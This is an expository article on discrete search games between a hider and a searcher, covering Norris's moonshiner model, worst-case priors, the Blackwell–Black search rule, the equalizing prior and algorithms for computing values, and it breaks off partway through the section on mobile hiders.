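# Search games against a worst-case prior, with hiders who can move between searches

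## What is a search game, and what is a worst-case prior?

A search game is a mathematical model of two opponents, one of whom hides while the other looks for him. In the discrete version, the hider picks one of n known locations, and the searcher checks them one at a time until she finds him. Each look takes time and can fail even at the right location. She wants a short search and he wants a long one, so each has to consider what the other will do. Search games belong to game theory and to operations research, which grew out of the scientific study of military operations in the Second World War. Researchers have applied them to submarines, arms inspections, fugitives and animals hiding from predators.

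### The agent and the moonshiner

Norris (1962), in *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader*, a report based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, introduces the problem with a story. A moonshiner runs an illegal still in the hills of Tennessee, and a federal agent arrives to catch him. The still can be in any of several locations, which both players know, and the agent searches one each day. Because the moonshiner hides the still well, searching the right location i finds it only with probability q_i, the detection probability of that location, which both players also know. The still earns the moonshiner one unit of profit a day. He learns through spies where the agent has looked, and he can move the still at night, but then he has to destroy the batch in progress and loses μ units.

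Every location has a detection probability above zero, so the agent will eventually catch the moonshiner, but she can influence how much he earns first. Norris assumes that she wants to keep his profit as low as possible, to deter the crime. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning that every unit he gains is a unit she loses. If the moonshiner never moves, his profit is the number of days the search lasts.

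Norris had in mind an application to arms control. An inspector visits the places where a country could be making banned weapons. She has no reason to assume that the country is honouring the treaty, so she plans as if a secret factory exists. Norris did not claim that his model was valid for this purpose (he had left out all the politics) and was content to study the game for its own sake.

Search theory was then twenty years old. *Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) dates its first technical report, on hunting submarines, to May 1942, and *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) dates the start of the academic field to Bernard Koopman's *Search and Screening* of 1946. The submarines in that theory stayed still or moved without regard to the searcher. John von Neumann's hide-and-seek game of 1953 has a hider who thinks, but it lasts only one round. *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) gives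 the rules: the hider picks a cell in a square table of numbers, the seeker picks a row or a column, and if her line contains his cell he pays her the number in it. Von Neumann used the game to recast the assignment problem, such as pairing workers with jobs at the least total cost, and *A Generalization of von Neumann’s Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) extends that reduction. Norris could find no paper on "two-sided" search, although *A Bibliography of Search Theory and Reconnaissance Theory Literature* (Enslow, 1966) lists a reconnaissance game from 1949. *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game* (Bram, 1963), a US Navy memorandum published four months after Norris's report, studies a hider who stays put in one of any number of locations. Hohzaki calls it an extension of Norris, but its only reference is to a textbook, and *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter,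 2025) credits Bram with the discrete game and leaves Norris out. Many accounts start later, with Rufus Isaacs's book *Differential Games* (1965), where a monster hunts a princess through a continuous space. Neither can see the other, which *Numerical Approaches to the ‘Princess and Monster’ Game on the Interval* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2006) gives as the difference between a search game and a game of pursuit.

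### Strategies and value

Take two locations, a hider who cannot move, and looks that never miss. A pure strategy is a complete plan that leaves nothing to chance. The hider has two of them, one for each location, and the searcher has two sensible ones, one for each order of looking. The number of looks she needs is:

| | Look at 1, then 2 | Look at 2, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide at 1 | 1 | 2 |
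| Hide at 2 | 2 | 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. If the hider hides at 1, the searcher's best response is to look at 1 first. If the searcher looks at 1 first, the hider's best response is to hide at 2. The searcher should then start at 2, and the responses keep cycling in this way. If either player settles on a pure strategy, the other can exploit it.

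So they randomise. A player with a mixed strategy draws one pure strategy at random before play begins and sticks to it. The searcher needs 1.5 looks on average if she tosses a fair coin to choose the order, wherever he is, and also if he tosses one to choose the location, whatever she does. Neither can guarantee a better result, so 1.5 is the value of the game. A player with a behavioural strategy instead makes a fresh random choice at each decision. Norris points out that players who remember everything they have seen and done lose nothing by using behavioural strategies, and he relies on them more and more once he lets the hider move.

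Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalizes this. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the largest expected gain one player can guarantee equals the smallest limit the other can put on their expected loss, and each player has a mixed strategy that achieves this value (Theorem of the Day, *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*). Karlin and Peres (2015) stress in *Game Theory, Alive* that the guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy, so the hider can publish his probabilities as long as he keeps the outcome of the draw secret.

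### From the prior to the worst-case prior

To the searcher, the hider's mixed strategy is a prior, which gives the probability h_i that he is at each location i before her next look. A searcher who knows the prior only has to solve an optimisation problem. For example, if she knows that he is at location 1 with probability 0.9, she looks there first, needs 1.1 looks on average, and has no reason to randomise.

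Suppose instead that the 0.9 was her own guess, and that the hider can work it out. He goes to location 2, and she needs two looks. If she tosses the coin, she needs 1.5 looks on average wherever he hides. That is 0.4 more than if she trusts a correct guess, and 0.5 fewer than if she trusts one he has exploited. Whether the coin toss is worthwhile depends on how far she can trust the guess.

Norris's way into the problem is to make the hider announce his prior and then ask how long the search will take. With two locations the prior is one number, h₁, since the hider is at location 2 with probability 1 − h₁. Fix any search plan. Let a be its expected time if he is at location 1, and b its expected time if he is at location 2. Against the prior the plan takes

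a·h₁ + b·(1 − h₁)

on average. Plotted against h₁, this is a straight line from b at the left edge to a at the right. Every plan has its own line. A searcher who knows h₁ chooses the plan whose line is lowest at that point, so her best achievable time, U(h₁), follows the underside of the whole bundle of lines, their lower envelope. An envelope of this kind is always concave, meaning that a straight line joining two points on it never passes above it. (Norris writes "convex", but his definition is the one now used for concave.)

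In the two-look game, the lines are 2 − h₁ and 1 + h₁. Their envelope rises from 1 at the left edge to 1.5 at h₁ = 1/2, then falls back to 1 at the right edge. At the edges, the searcher knows where the hider is and looks there first, so the envelope is lowest there.

Looks that can miss add infinitely many lines. Let each look at the right location succeed with probability 1/2. These are some of the plans that form the envelope:

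| Plan | Expected looks if he is at 1 | Expected looks if he is at 2 | Best for h₁ between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2, 1, … | 4 | 3 | 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 3 | 4 | 1/2 and 2/3 |
| 1, then 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 2.5 | 5 | 2/3 and 4/5 |
| 1, 1, then 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 2.25 | 6 | 4/5 and 8/9 |

The pieces keep getting shorter towards the edges, where the envelope falls to 2, the average number of looks the searcher needs to find a hider whose location she knows. The envelope peaks at 3.5, when h₁ = 1/2.

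The worst-case prior is the prior at the peak, where the searcher gets the worst result even when she responds as well as possible. A prior that is worst for one particular plan may not be the worst-case prior. The plan "1, then 2" does worst when the hider is certain to be at location 2, but that prior is very good for a searcher who knows it, because she can look there first.

### Why the peak is also the hider's best strategy

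If the hider commits first, a searcher who responds perfectly limits his payoff to U(h₁), whatever h₁ he picks. The most he can secure is therefore the maximum of U, called the max-min.

The searcher may instead commit first, to a mixture of plans. Mixing plans averages their lines, so a mixture is also a straight line, and the hider will choose whichever end of it is higher. The searcher therefore wants the higher end to be as low as possible. The envelope lies under all her lines, so none of them can pass below its peak, and no mixture can have both ends lower than the peak. Two lines cross at the peak, one rising and one falling, and some weighted average of them is level at the peak's height. This height is the min-max, and it equals the max-min.

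Norris computes a less symmetrical case, in which a look succeeds with probability 0.488 at location 1 and 0.5904 at location 2. The peak is at h₁ = 0.5475, so the hider slightly favours location 1, where looks fail more often. Two plans do equally well against this prior. One repeats the cycle 2112121 and takes on average 3.549 looks if the hider is at location 1 and 2.827 if he is at location 2. The other repeats 1212121 and takes on average 3.025 and 3.461 looks respectively. If the searcher uses the first plan with probability 0.377 and the second with probability 0.623, both averages come to 3.222, which is the value of the game. A random choice that leaves the opponent indifferent between his options, as hers does, is called an equalizing strategy.

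Finding the worst-case prior is therefore only part of the searcher's job. Against h₁ = 1/2 in the two-look game, both search orders are best responses. If she always uses the same one, the hider will learn to hide in the place she searches second, and she will need two looks every time. To protect herself, she has to mix the best responses in the right proportions.

Occasionally a single plan has a level line. With both detection probabilities at 1/2, the plan 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, … takes 3.5 looks on average wherever the hider is. This example disproves Bram's belief that the searcher could never have such a plan when all the detection probabilities are equal. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, credit William Ruckle (1991) with an optimal deterministic sequence for the case where every detection probability is one half.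 Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, identify several cases where a single plan is enough and several where no single plan is. They care about this because a searcher with a single optimal plan doesn't have to choose one at random, and so won't second-guess the random choice if the search goes badly.

With n locations, the lines become planes (strictly, hyperplanes) and the roof becomes a dome, but the argument is the same. The worst-case prior, at the top of the dome, always gives every location some probability. If it gave a location zero probability, the searcher's best responses would never visit that location, and a hider who went there would never be found.

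### Does a value exist when there are infinitely many plans?

The minimax theorem assumes that both players have finitely many pure strategies. When looks can miss, the searcher may have to return to the same location any number of times, so each of her pure strategies is an endless sequence of looks, and there are uncountably many such sequences. The theorem therefore does not apply, and infinite games do not always have a value.

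This game has a value because the hider still has finitely many pure strategies. Dulmage and Peck (1956), in *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, cite Abraham Wald's theorem that any bounded game has a value if one player has finitely many pure strategies. Search times have no upper bound, since a plan that skips location 3 never finds a hider there. But they cannot be negative, and Lidbetter notes that under standard results this lower bound is enough for the game to have a value.

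Bram's memorandum sketches a geometric proof. Each plan corresponds to a point with n coordinates, where the i-th is the expected time if the hider is at location i. These points and the points for mixtures of plans form a convex set. A second region contains every point whose coordinates are all below some number. As that number rises, the region grows until it touches the convex set, and the number at which they touch is the value of the game. A plane separates the two regions there, and its coefficients are the hider's optimal probabilities.

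This gives the hider an optimal strategy, but it gives the searcher only strategies that come as close to the value as she likes. Bram spent most of his memorandum on the remaining step, showing that the convex set includes its boundary. The searcher can then achieve the value exactly, and she needs to mix at most n plans. Lidbetter cites a 2023 paper for this result, but Bram had proved it sixty years earlier for looks that all take the same time.

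### The simplest case

Let there be n identical locations, looks that never miss, and a hider who cannot move. If he picks each location with probability 1/n, then in whatever order the searcher goes, he is equally likely to be first, second or last on her list. The search takes

(1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2

looks on average. If she puts the locations in a random order, she also needs (n + 1)/2 on average wherever he is. Each player can guarantee that number, so it is the value. For five locations it is three looks, whereas a searcher with a fixed order that the hider knows would need five.

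The searcher can play optimally using only n of the n! possible orders, or 5 of 120 when there are five locations. In the strategy Lidbetter describes, she arranges the locations in a circle, chooses a starting point at random, and goes round clockwise.

### Time to capture, or probability of capture

In Norris's and Bram's games the search continues until it succeeds, and the payoff is the expected time that takes. In other models the searcher has a limited number of looks, and the payoff is her probability of success before they run out. Hohzaki cites a 1981 paper by Subelman for this version with a hider who stays put. The biological model that Shmuel Gal and Jérôme Casas published in 2014 also has this form, with a predator that tires and has to stop. The searcher is now maximising the payoff, so her best result is the upper envelope of the lines, and the worst-case prior is at its lowest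 point.

Morse names both criteria and says that they require the same strategies in many cases. This is true in the simplest case above. If the searcher has k looks at n identical locations, the uniform prior and the random order are still optimal, and the searcher succeeds with probability k/n.

When detection probabilities are unequal, the worst-case prior for capture probability can differ from the one for expected search time. Suppose a look at location 1 misses half the time and a look at location 2 never misses. If the searcher has a single look, she succeeds with probability h₁/2 at location 1 and 1 − h₁ at location 2. The hider minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, which gives h₁ = 2/3 and a capture probability of 1/3. If she can search until she finds him, the expected-time envelope peaks at h₁ = 4/5, where the value is 2.4 looks. The hider should therefore choose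 the harder location more often against an unlimited search than against a single look.

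## How should one search for a hider who cannot move?

The envelopes in the two-location examples came from lists of plans, each best for some range of priors. Drawing the envelope for any other game requires the searcher's best response to every prior the hider could choose. If the hider cannot move, a short rule gives that response. Finding the top of the envelope is harder, and for most games nobody has a formula for it.

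### The best response to a known prior

The searcher learns something from every failed look. If she looks at location i and finds nobody, the hider is less likely to be there than before and more likely to be anywhere else. By Bayes' rule, the new probabilities are

h_i(1 − q_i) / (1 − h_i q_i) at location i, and h_j / (1 − h_i q_i) at every other location j.

The denominator is the probability that the look fails. If there are two locations, h₁ is 1/2 and both detection probabilities are 1/2, a failed look at location 1 lowers h₁ to 1/3, and a failed look at location 2 then raises it back to 1/2. The order of the looks does not affect the final probabilities. After m failed looks at location i, h_i is proportional to its starting value times (1 − q_i)^m.

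In the games of Norris and Bram described so far, all looks take the same time. Suppose now that a look at location i takes t_i units of time. The searcher's best response is to look wherever

h_i q_i / t_i

is largest, using the current probabilities, and to repeat the calculation after every failure. The ratio is her chance of finding the hider per unit of time spent. Say that h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.4, that both detection probabilities are 1/2, and that a look takes two hours at location 1 and one hour at location 2. The ratios are 0.15 and 0.2, so she starts at location 2, even though he is probably at location 1.

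Lidbetter credits the rule to David Blackwell, whose solution another author reported in 1964, and to W. L. Black, who found it independently in 1965. Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2021), in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*, also name Norris and Bram among those who proved it, and call any sequence that follows the rule a Gittins search sequence. The name comes from John Gittins, who solved the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. His solution gives each machine an index and always plays the machine with the highest one. The search problem is an easy special case of the bandit problem.

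Under this rule the searcher plans only one look ahead, so the rule is not obviously optimal. Black's proof uses a graph with the time spent searching on the horizontal axis and the probability that the hider is still at large on the vertical axis. The graph starts at height 1 and drops a step after each look. Each look contributes a rectangle whose width is the time the look takes and whose height is the probability that the searcher has to make it. The total area of the rectangles is the expected search time.

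A sloping line across each rectangle, from its top left corner to the point on its right side level with the top of the next rectangle, divides it into a triangle above and a trapezium below. For the m-th look at location i, the triangle has base t_i and height h_i(1 − q_i)^(m−1) q_i, which is the probability that this look finds the hider. Any search with a finite expected time must eventually include every one of these looks, so it contains the same triangles in some order, and their total area is fixed.

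Only the trapezia depend on the order. Their sloping tops join up into a single line that descends from height 1, and the area under that line is smallest when the steepest pieces come first. The steepness of a piece is its triangle's height divided by its base:

h_i(1 − q_i)^(m−1) q_i / t_i.

The searcher can carry out the looks sorted by this number, because the slopes for any one location get shallower with each look, so the second look there never comes before the first. The current value of h_i q_i / t_i is the same number divided by the probability that the hider is still at large. Since that probability is the same for all locations, choosing the largest ratio at each step produces the sorted order.

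### The equalizing prior

A hider who knows the rule might try to make it useless. He can do so for the first look by choosing h_i in proportion to t_i/q_i, which makes all the ratios equal. This is the equalizing prior:

h_i = (t_i/q_i) / (t₁/q₁ + … + t_n/q_n).

The hider is more likely to choose a location where searching is slow or unreliable. The searcher has no preference about where to look first, but she may well have a preference about where to look second.

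If all the detection probabilities are equal, this is the worst-case prior. Take looks of one unit each, so that the equalizing prior gives every location probability 1/n. A best response starts with a round of n looks, one at each location in any order. If the whole round fails, every probability has shrunk by the same factor, so the prior is uniform again and the searcher starts another round. She finds the hider in round k with probability q(1 − q)^(k−1). By then she has spent (k − 1)n looks on earlier rounds, and she needs (n + 1)/2 more on average in the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/q, so the search takes

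n(1/q − 1) + (n + 1)/2 = n/q − (n − 1)/2

looks on average. For two locations and q = 1/2 this is 3.5, the height of the peak found earlier.

The searcher can keep the expected number of searches to (n + 1)/2, wherever the hider is. One way is to arrange the n locations in a circle, start at a random one, and go round in the same order until she finds him. Bui and colleagues show that she needs only two sequences. She tosses a coin to choose either 1, 2, …, n or n, …, 2, 1, and repeats that sequence. A location that is i-th in one order is (n − i + 1)-th in the other, so its average position is (n + 1)/2.

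They also solve the game in which every location has the same detection probability q but the search times t_i differ. The hider chooses location i with probability t_i/T, where T is the time one full round takes, and the searcher uses the same probabilities to choose her starting point on the circle. The value of the game is T/q − (Σ_{i<j} t_i t_j)/T. If q = 1/2 and there are two locations that take one and three hours to search, the hider chooses the slower one with probability 3/4, and the search takes 7.25 hours on average.

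### When the equalizing prior fails

The equalizing prior makes the searcher's first decision as hard as possible, so when all looks take the same time, it is the worst-case prior against a searcher who has only one look. But in the earlier example with detection probabilities 1/2 and 1, it was not the worst-case prior for a longer search.

Lidbetter analyzes a similar case, in which each look takes one unit and succeeds with probability 1/2 at location 1 and 15/16 at location 2. Four failed looks at location 1 and one at location 2 leave the hider's location probabilities unchanged, since (1/2)⁴ = 1 − 15/16. The equalizing prior puts probability h₁ = 15/23, or about 0.652, on location 1. A best response to this prior consists of blocks of five looks, each either 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 or 2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

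| Plan | Expected looks if he is at 1 | Expected looks if he is at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 repeated | 3.067 | 1.333 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 repeated | 2.533 | 2.333 |
| 1, then 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 repeated | 2.267 | 3.333 |

The first two plans are the extreme best responses to the equalizing prior, and both take longer to find a hider at location 1 than at location 2. Any mixture of them does too, so the hider gains by choosing location 1 more often. He should raise h₁ until the searcher's best first look is at location 1 and a failure there returns her to the equalizing prior. This happens at h₁ = 15/19, or about 0.789. The best responses are now the second plan and the third, which takes longer to find a hider at location 2. The searcher uses the second with probability 16/19 and the third with probability 3/19, and the value is 142/57, or about 2.491 looks.

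With the equalizing prior, the hider would have lasted 2.464 looks on average, about one per cent less. A searcher who picked just one of the best responses to that prior could do much worse. If she always repeats the sequence 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, a hider at location 1 lasts more than three looks on average.

Clarkson and Lin argue that the equalizing prior errs because it accounts only for a look's immediate benefit, the chance of finding the hider now. A look also has a future benefit, since a failed look at a location with a high detection probability nearly rules that location out. A hider who cannot move should therefore also avoid places where the searcher learns a lot from failing. In 3,049 of the 5,000 random two-location games they generated, the equalizing prior was not optimal. In 3,001 of those, the worst-case prior put more probability than the equalizing prior on the location with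 the smaller future benefit.

With two locations and looks of equal length, there is one known family of games with unequal detection probabilities in which the equalizing prior is safe. Roberts and Gittins showed in 1978 that it is optimal if

(1 − q₁)^s = (1 − q₂)^(s+1)

for a whole number s from 1 to 12. (Lidbetter's review prints q₁ on both sides, which would make the equation true only when q₁ is 0 or 1. Bui and colleagues give the correct version.) Both papers state the result as "if and only if" s is at most 12. This can only be a statement about all the games with a given s taken together, because the equalizing prior remains optimal for some games with larger s. If both detection probabilities are close enough to 1, the first two looks nearly always settle the matter. Starting at location 1 then favours the searcher if the hider is there, starting at location 2 favours her if he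 is at 2, and she can balance the two. There seems to be no simple reason why the limit should be twelve, and Lidbetter omits the proof as "not terribly instructive".

### Norris's example, look by look

Norris's two-location game, with its value of 3.222 looks, belongs to this family. Its escape probabilities, the chances that a look at the right location misses, are 0.512 = 0.8³ at location 1 and 0.4096 = 0.8⁴ at location 2. Four failed looks at location 1 therefore have the same effect as three at location 2, so after all seven the hider's location probabilities return to their initial values. The Roberts–Gittins condition holds with s = 3 if one swaps the location labels, so the worst-case prior should be the equalizing one. That prior is 0.5904/(0.488 + 0.5904) = 0.5475, which matches the figure Norris obtained by finding the peak.

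Here is how the searcher's probabilities change over one cycle if she breaks the opening tie in favour of location 1.

| Look | h₁ before the look | Chance of success at 1 | Chance of success at 2 | She looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1 (tie) |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.187 | 0.365 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.213 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.204 | 1 |
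| 6 | 0.492 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.703 | 0.343 | 0.176 | 1 |

If all seven looks fail, h₁ returns to 0.547 and she faces the tie again. If she breaks it the other way, she gets the cycle 2112121, which differs from 1212121 only in its first two looks.

Because the plan repeats, its expected time solves a short equation. Let a be the expected number of looks that 1212121 takes to find a hider at location 1. She looks there on looks 1, 3, 5 and 7, and if she misses him all four times she has spent seven looks and has to start again:

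a = 0.488 × (1 + 3 × 0.512 + 5 × 0.512² + 7 × 0.512³) + 0.512⁴ × (7 + a).

This gives a = 3.025. Similar equations give the other three expected times used to calculate the searcher's mixture, in which 1212121 has probability 0.623 and 2112121 has probability 0.377.

If the hider chose a much more lopsided prior, the searcher would still soon reach these cycles. Norris shows that she would look repeatedly at the likelier location until h₁ entered a band, here from 0.382 to 0.747, and that best-response looks would then keep it there. The peak of the envelope always lies inside this band.

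### Why one random choice is enough

The searcher in this example makes a single random choice before she starts, then follows a fixed sequence until she finds the hider. She loses nothing by deciding so early, because the hider can't respond to what she does and all she learns during the search is that each look has failed, which she can plan for in advance. Making new random choices during the search can also be optimal. Lidbetter notes that when the locations are identical, she may draw a new starting point at the beginning of every round.

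The searcher must randomise how she breaks ties. All best responses to a given prior follow the same rule, so they can differ only where two or more locations have equal ratios. If she always favoured location 1 in a tie, the hider could exploit this by choosing location 2. A best response could break every tie differently, which would leave infinitely many sequences to consider. Clarkson and colleagues prove that she needs only sequences that each use a single order of preference to break all ties. There are at most n! of these, and she needs to mix at most n of them. Their proof allows any search times.

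Sometimes she does not need to randomise. Suppose there are two identical locations, and she searches in rounds, looking once in each location per round. Searching a location first saves her a look if she finds the hider there in that round. To treat both locations equally, she needs a total probability of 1/2 of finding him in the rounds that start at location 1. When q = 1/2, she finds him in the first round with probability 1/2 and in a later round with probability 1/2. She can therefore search 1, 2 in the first round and 2, 1 in every later round, which is the plan with the level line met earlier.

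If q is below 1/2, the rounds carry smaller amounts of probability and the searcher can always divide them into two equal shares, but if q is above 1/2 she cannot, because the first round alone carries more than half. Bui and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies to any number of identical locations, so a single optimal sequence exists if q is at most 1/2 but not if it is greater. In Norris's game the first cycle of seven looks carries 93 per cent of the probability, but neither cycle should have a share above 62.3 per cent, so the searcher has to randomise.

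A single plan can also be optimal because the envelope is flat at its maximum. Clarkson and colleagues give an example with detection probabilities of 0.4 and 0.64 and search times of 1 and 0.6. The plan 1, 2, 1, repeated, takes 3.0625 units of time on average wherever the hider is. It is a best response to every prior with h₁ between 8/11 and 40/49, so every prior in that range is a worst case.

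### Computing the value when there is no formula

These solutions depend on the prior returning to its starting point after a whole number of looks at each location. For two locations, this requires the ratio of the logarithms of the escape probabilities to be rational. If the ratio is irrational, the prior never returns exactly and the sequence of looks never settles into a cycle. One can always approximate the ratio with a nearby fraction. Norris points out that the resulting mistakes come mostly late, when the search has probably ended, but a close approximation may need a very long cycle.

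He also warns against rounding a detection probability up to 1. A searcher who does this looks at the location once and never goes back, so if she misses the hider there, she never finds him.

The problem gets harder with more locations. With two, the hider chooses one number and the searcher mixes at most two plans. With three or more, solving the game means finding the top of a many-sided dome, and Lidbetter considers a general formula an unrealistic goal. Gittins and Roberts (1979), in *The search for an intelligent evader*, extended the two-location work to any number of locations, with an algorithm that estimates the hider's best prior. Lin and Singham (2015), in *Robust search policies against an intelligent evader*, proposed closing in on the value from above and below, but could not guarantee that their bounds would meet.

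The algorithm of Clarkson and Lin does guarantee it. It keeps a short list of plans for the searcher and improves the list in rounds:

1. Start with n best responses to the equalizing prior, each with a different order of preference for breaking ties.
2. Solve the game in which the searcher can use only the plans on the list. This game is finite, so a linear program (a standard optimisation routine) finds its value and the hider's best prior. The value is an upper bound for the full game, since a searcher with fewer plans can't do better than one with all of them.
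3. Use the Blackwell–Black rule to find a best response to that prior. Its expected time is a lower bound, because the hider can secure that much by using the prior.
4. If the bounds are close enough, stop. Otherwise add the new plan to the list and go back to step 2.

The linear program also needs a lower bound on each h_i. Without one, the hider's best prior against a poor list may put him at a single location with probability 1. The best response to that prior never visits the other locations, so adding it to the list doesn't help the searcher. Clarkson and Lin derive bounds low enough to exclude no worst-case prior, using the fact that the value cannot exceed the sum of the t_i/q_i, which is the value when the hider can move freely.

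Lidbetter's example with detection probabilities 1/2 and 15/16 can be worked through by hand. The list starts with the first two plans in the table above. Their lines both rise towards location 1, so in the first round the hider puts as much probability on location 1 as the floor allows.

| Round | Hider's best h₁ against the list | Upper bound | Best response to that prior | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
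| 1 | 0.938 | 2.521 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 repeated | 2.269 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 2.506 | 1, then 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 repeated | 2.410 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 2.491 | already on the list | 2.491 |

The bounds meet in the third round at 142/57, the value of the game. In general, the upper bound falls in every round until it reaches the value. The lower bound can decrease from one round to the next, but it also converges to the value.

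Clarkson and Lin tested the algorithm on random games with detection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and search times between 1 and 5. On average, it needed between four and five rounds with two locations and 73 with eight to bring the bounds within a tenth of a per cent of each other. It needed about seven rounds with two locations and 113 with eight to reduce the gap to one part in a million.

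The equalizing prior is a shortcut for the hider, and in the same games it was exactly optimal in 43 per cent of those with two locations but only 7 per cent of those with five. Even so, with eight locations the hider lost less than one per cent of the value on average by using it, and no more than 1.78 per cent in 95 per cent of the games. When all the detection probabilities were above 0.5, it was optimal in 97.5 per cent of the five-location games. High detection probabilities help because they usually make the search short, and the equalizing prior is designed for the first look.

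The hider can therefore write down a nearly optimal strategy without a computer. The searcher can work out a best response to the equalizing prior just as easily, but Lidbetter's example shows that the hider may be able to exploit a single best response. The searcher needs the linear program to find the right mixture.

### Two hidden objects

If the searcher has to find two objects, she may have to keep searching after she finds the first. Her plan can no longer be a simple list of places to look, since where she looks next may depend on where she found the first object.

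Suppose first that looks never miss and that one look at a location uncovers everything there. The hider then does best to put the objects in different locations. In Lidbetter's solution, the hider chooses each set of locations with probability proportional to the product of their search times. With two objects, three locations and looks that each take one unit of time, all three pairs are equally likely and the search takes 8/3 looks on average. When the searcher finds the first object, the remaining one is still hidden optimally, so she gains nothing by adapting her search to what she has found.

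Kleiner (2026), in *An Exact Solution of the Two-Ball Multi-Look Search Game with Three Boxes*, changes one rule so that each opening of a box removes a single object or shows that the box is empty. After finding one object, the searcher doesn't know whether the other is in the same box, so the hider now has a reason to put both in the same box. With three boxes, he has six possible placements. The boxes can have different opening costs, a ≥ b ≥ c, and the searcher wants to keep the total cost low.

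The searcher has 72 plans that never open a box needlessly, each a decision tree. She can start with any of the three boxes. If she finds an object, one is left, and she can try the boxes in any of six orders. If she fails, both objects are in the other two boxes, and she has four options because she chooses which to open first and whether to stay with it after a success. This gives 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 plans. Only 42 of them differ in cost, because some trees open each box the same number of times as another tree does, wherever the objects are. The game is therefore finite, and a computer can solve it for any given costs. Kleiner solves it for all costs at once and shows that the value is the largest of three formulas.

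To write them down, let T₁ = a + b + c, let T₂ be the sum of all products of two costs (squares included), and let T₃ be the sum of all products of three. The formulas are

V₁ = a + T₂/T₁,

V₂ = (2T₃ − c²(a + b + 2c)) / (T₂ − c²),

V₃ = 2T₃/T₂.

Each belongs to a different way of hiding:

| Opening costs | Largest formula | Value | Placements the hider uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | V₃ | 10/3 | all six |
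| 3, 2, 1 | V₂ | 173/24, about 7.21 | all except both objects in the cheapest box |
| 5, 1, 1 | V₁ | 73/7, about 10.43 | only those with an object in the most expensive box |

The hider chooses each placement he uses with probability proportional to the product of the two opening costs, counting a box twice if it holds both objects. With costs of 5, 1 and 1, he puts both objects in the expensive box five times out of seven. A hider with one object has to give every location some probability, but this hider can safely rule out half of the placements because the searcher has to keep going until she has both objects. Because he always puts at least one object in the expensive box, the searcher has an optimal strategy, when V₁ is the largest formula, that always opens that box first and randomises only afterwards.

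## What changes when the hider can move freely after every failed look?

Norris's moonshiner loses μ units each time he moves his still. If μ is zero, he can stay where he is or move to any other location after every failed look without losing anything. He still sees where the agent looks, and she still can't see what he does. Nothing is subtracted for moving, so his payoff is again the expected number of looks. Norris treats this game as the opposite extreme to the one in which the hider cannot move. It is also far easier to solve, and short formulas give the value and both players' strategies for any number of locations.

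### A prior the hider can reset

When the hider stays put, the prior changes after each failed look according to Bayes' rule, and he can do nothing about it. A hider who moves can. With two locations, let x₁ be the probability that he moves to location 1 if he is at 2, and x₂ the probability that he moves to location 2 if he is at 1. Moving in this way changes h₁ into

h₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − h₁)x₁.

The hider can turn any prior into any other by choosing x₁ and x₂. Nothing he does before one look limits what he can do before the next, so he needs to think only one look ahead. If a prior is best for him before one look, it is best before every look.

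If the hider keeps the prior at the same h₁ throughout, a searcher who always looks at location 1 succeeds with probability h₁q₁ on each look and needs 1/(h₁q₁) looks on average. If she always looks at location 2, she needs 1/(h₂q₂). She will choose whichever is shorter, so the hider does best to make them equal by setting h₁q₁ = h₂q₂. This equalizing prior is often slightly wrong for an immobile hider, because it ignores what the searcher learns from a failed look. It is exactly right for a hider who can reset the prior, because resetting makes that information useless to her.

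### The value, proved from both sides

For n locations, and looks that all take the same time, let

V = 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/q_n.

The hider makes sure that before every look he is at location i with probability

h_i = (1/q_i)/V.

A look at any location i then succeeds with probability h_i q_i = 1/V, so the searcher's choice of location makes no difference. Each look has this chance of success whatever has happened before, so the search takes V looks on average.

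The searcher chooses each look at random, independently of all the others, and looks at location i with probability

y_i = (1/q_i)/V.

If the hider is at location i, the next look finds him with probability y_i q_i, which is also 1/V. This is true wherever he is and however he got there, so the search again takes V looks on average. The hider can guarantee at least V and the searcher can guarantee at most V, so V is the value of the game.

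If three locations have detection probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the value of the game is the sum of the reciprocals, 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 expected looks. Both players choose the locations with probabilities 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, so each look has a 1/9 chance of ending the game. The hider favours the third location because looks there usually fail. The searcher favours it too, because otherwise he could stay there and be found less often.

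Norris notes that the search takes V looks on average as long as either player plays optimally. In the game without moves, only the searcher's optimal strategy fixes the average in this way. A searcher who responds badly to the worst-case prior can take longer than that game's value, so the hider sometimes profits from her mistakes without changing his strategy. When he can move freely, he has to give up his own guarantee to exploit them.

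The same strategies are optimal if the searcher has only k looks and wants the highest probability of success. Either player's strategy fixes that probability at 1 − (1 − 1/V)^k. If the hider can't move, the optimal prior can differ between the two objectives, as it did with detection probabilities of 1/2 and 1. If the hider in that game can move freely, choosing location 1 with probability 2/3 is optimal for both objectives.

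### Two ways to keep the prior in place

The hider's strategy specifies the probability that he is in each location before each look, but not how he moves between locations. The simplest method is to draw a new location from the probabilities h_i before every look, regardless of where he is now. He can do this without knowing where the searcher has looked, but he has to move a lot.

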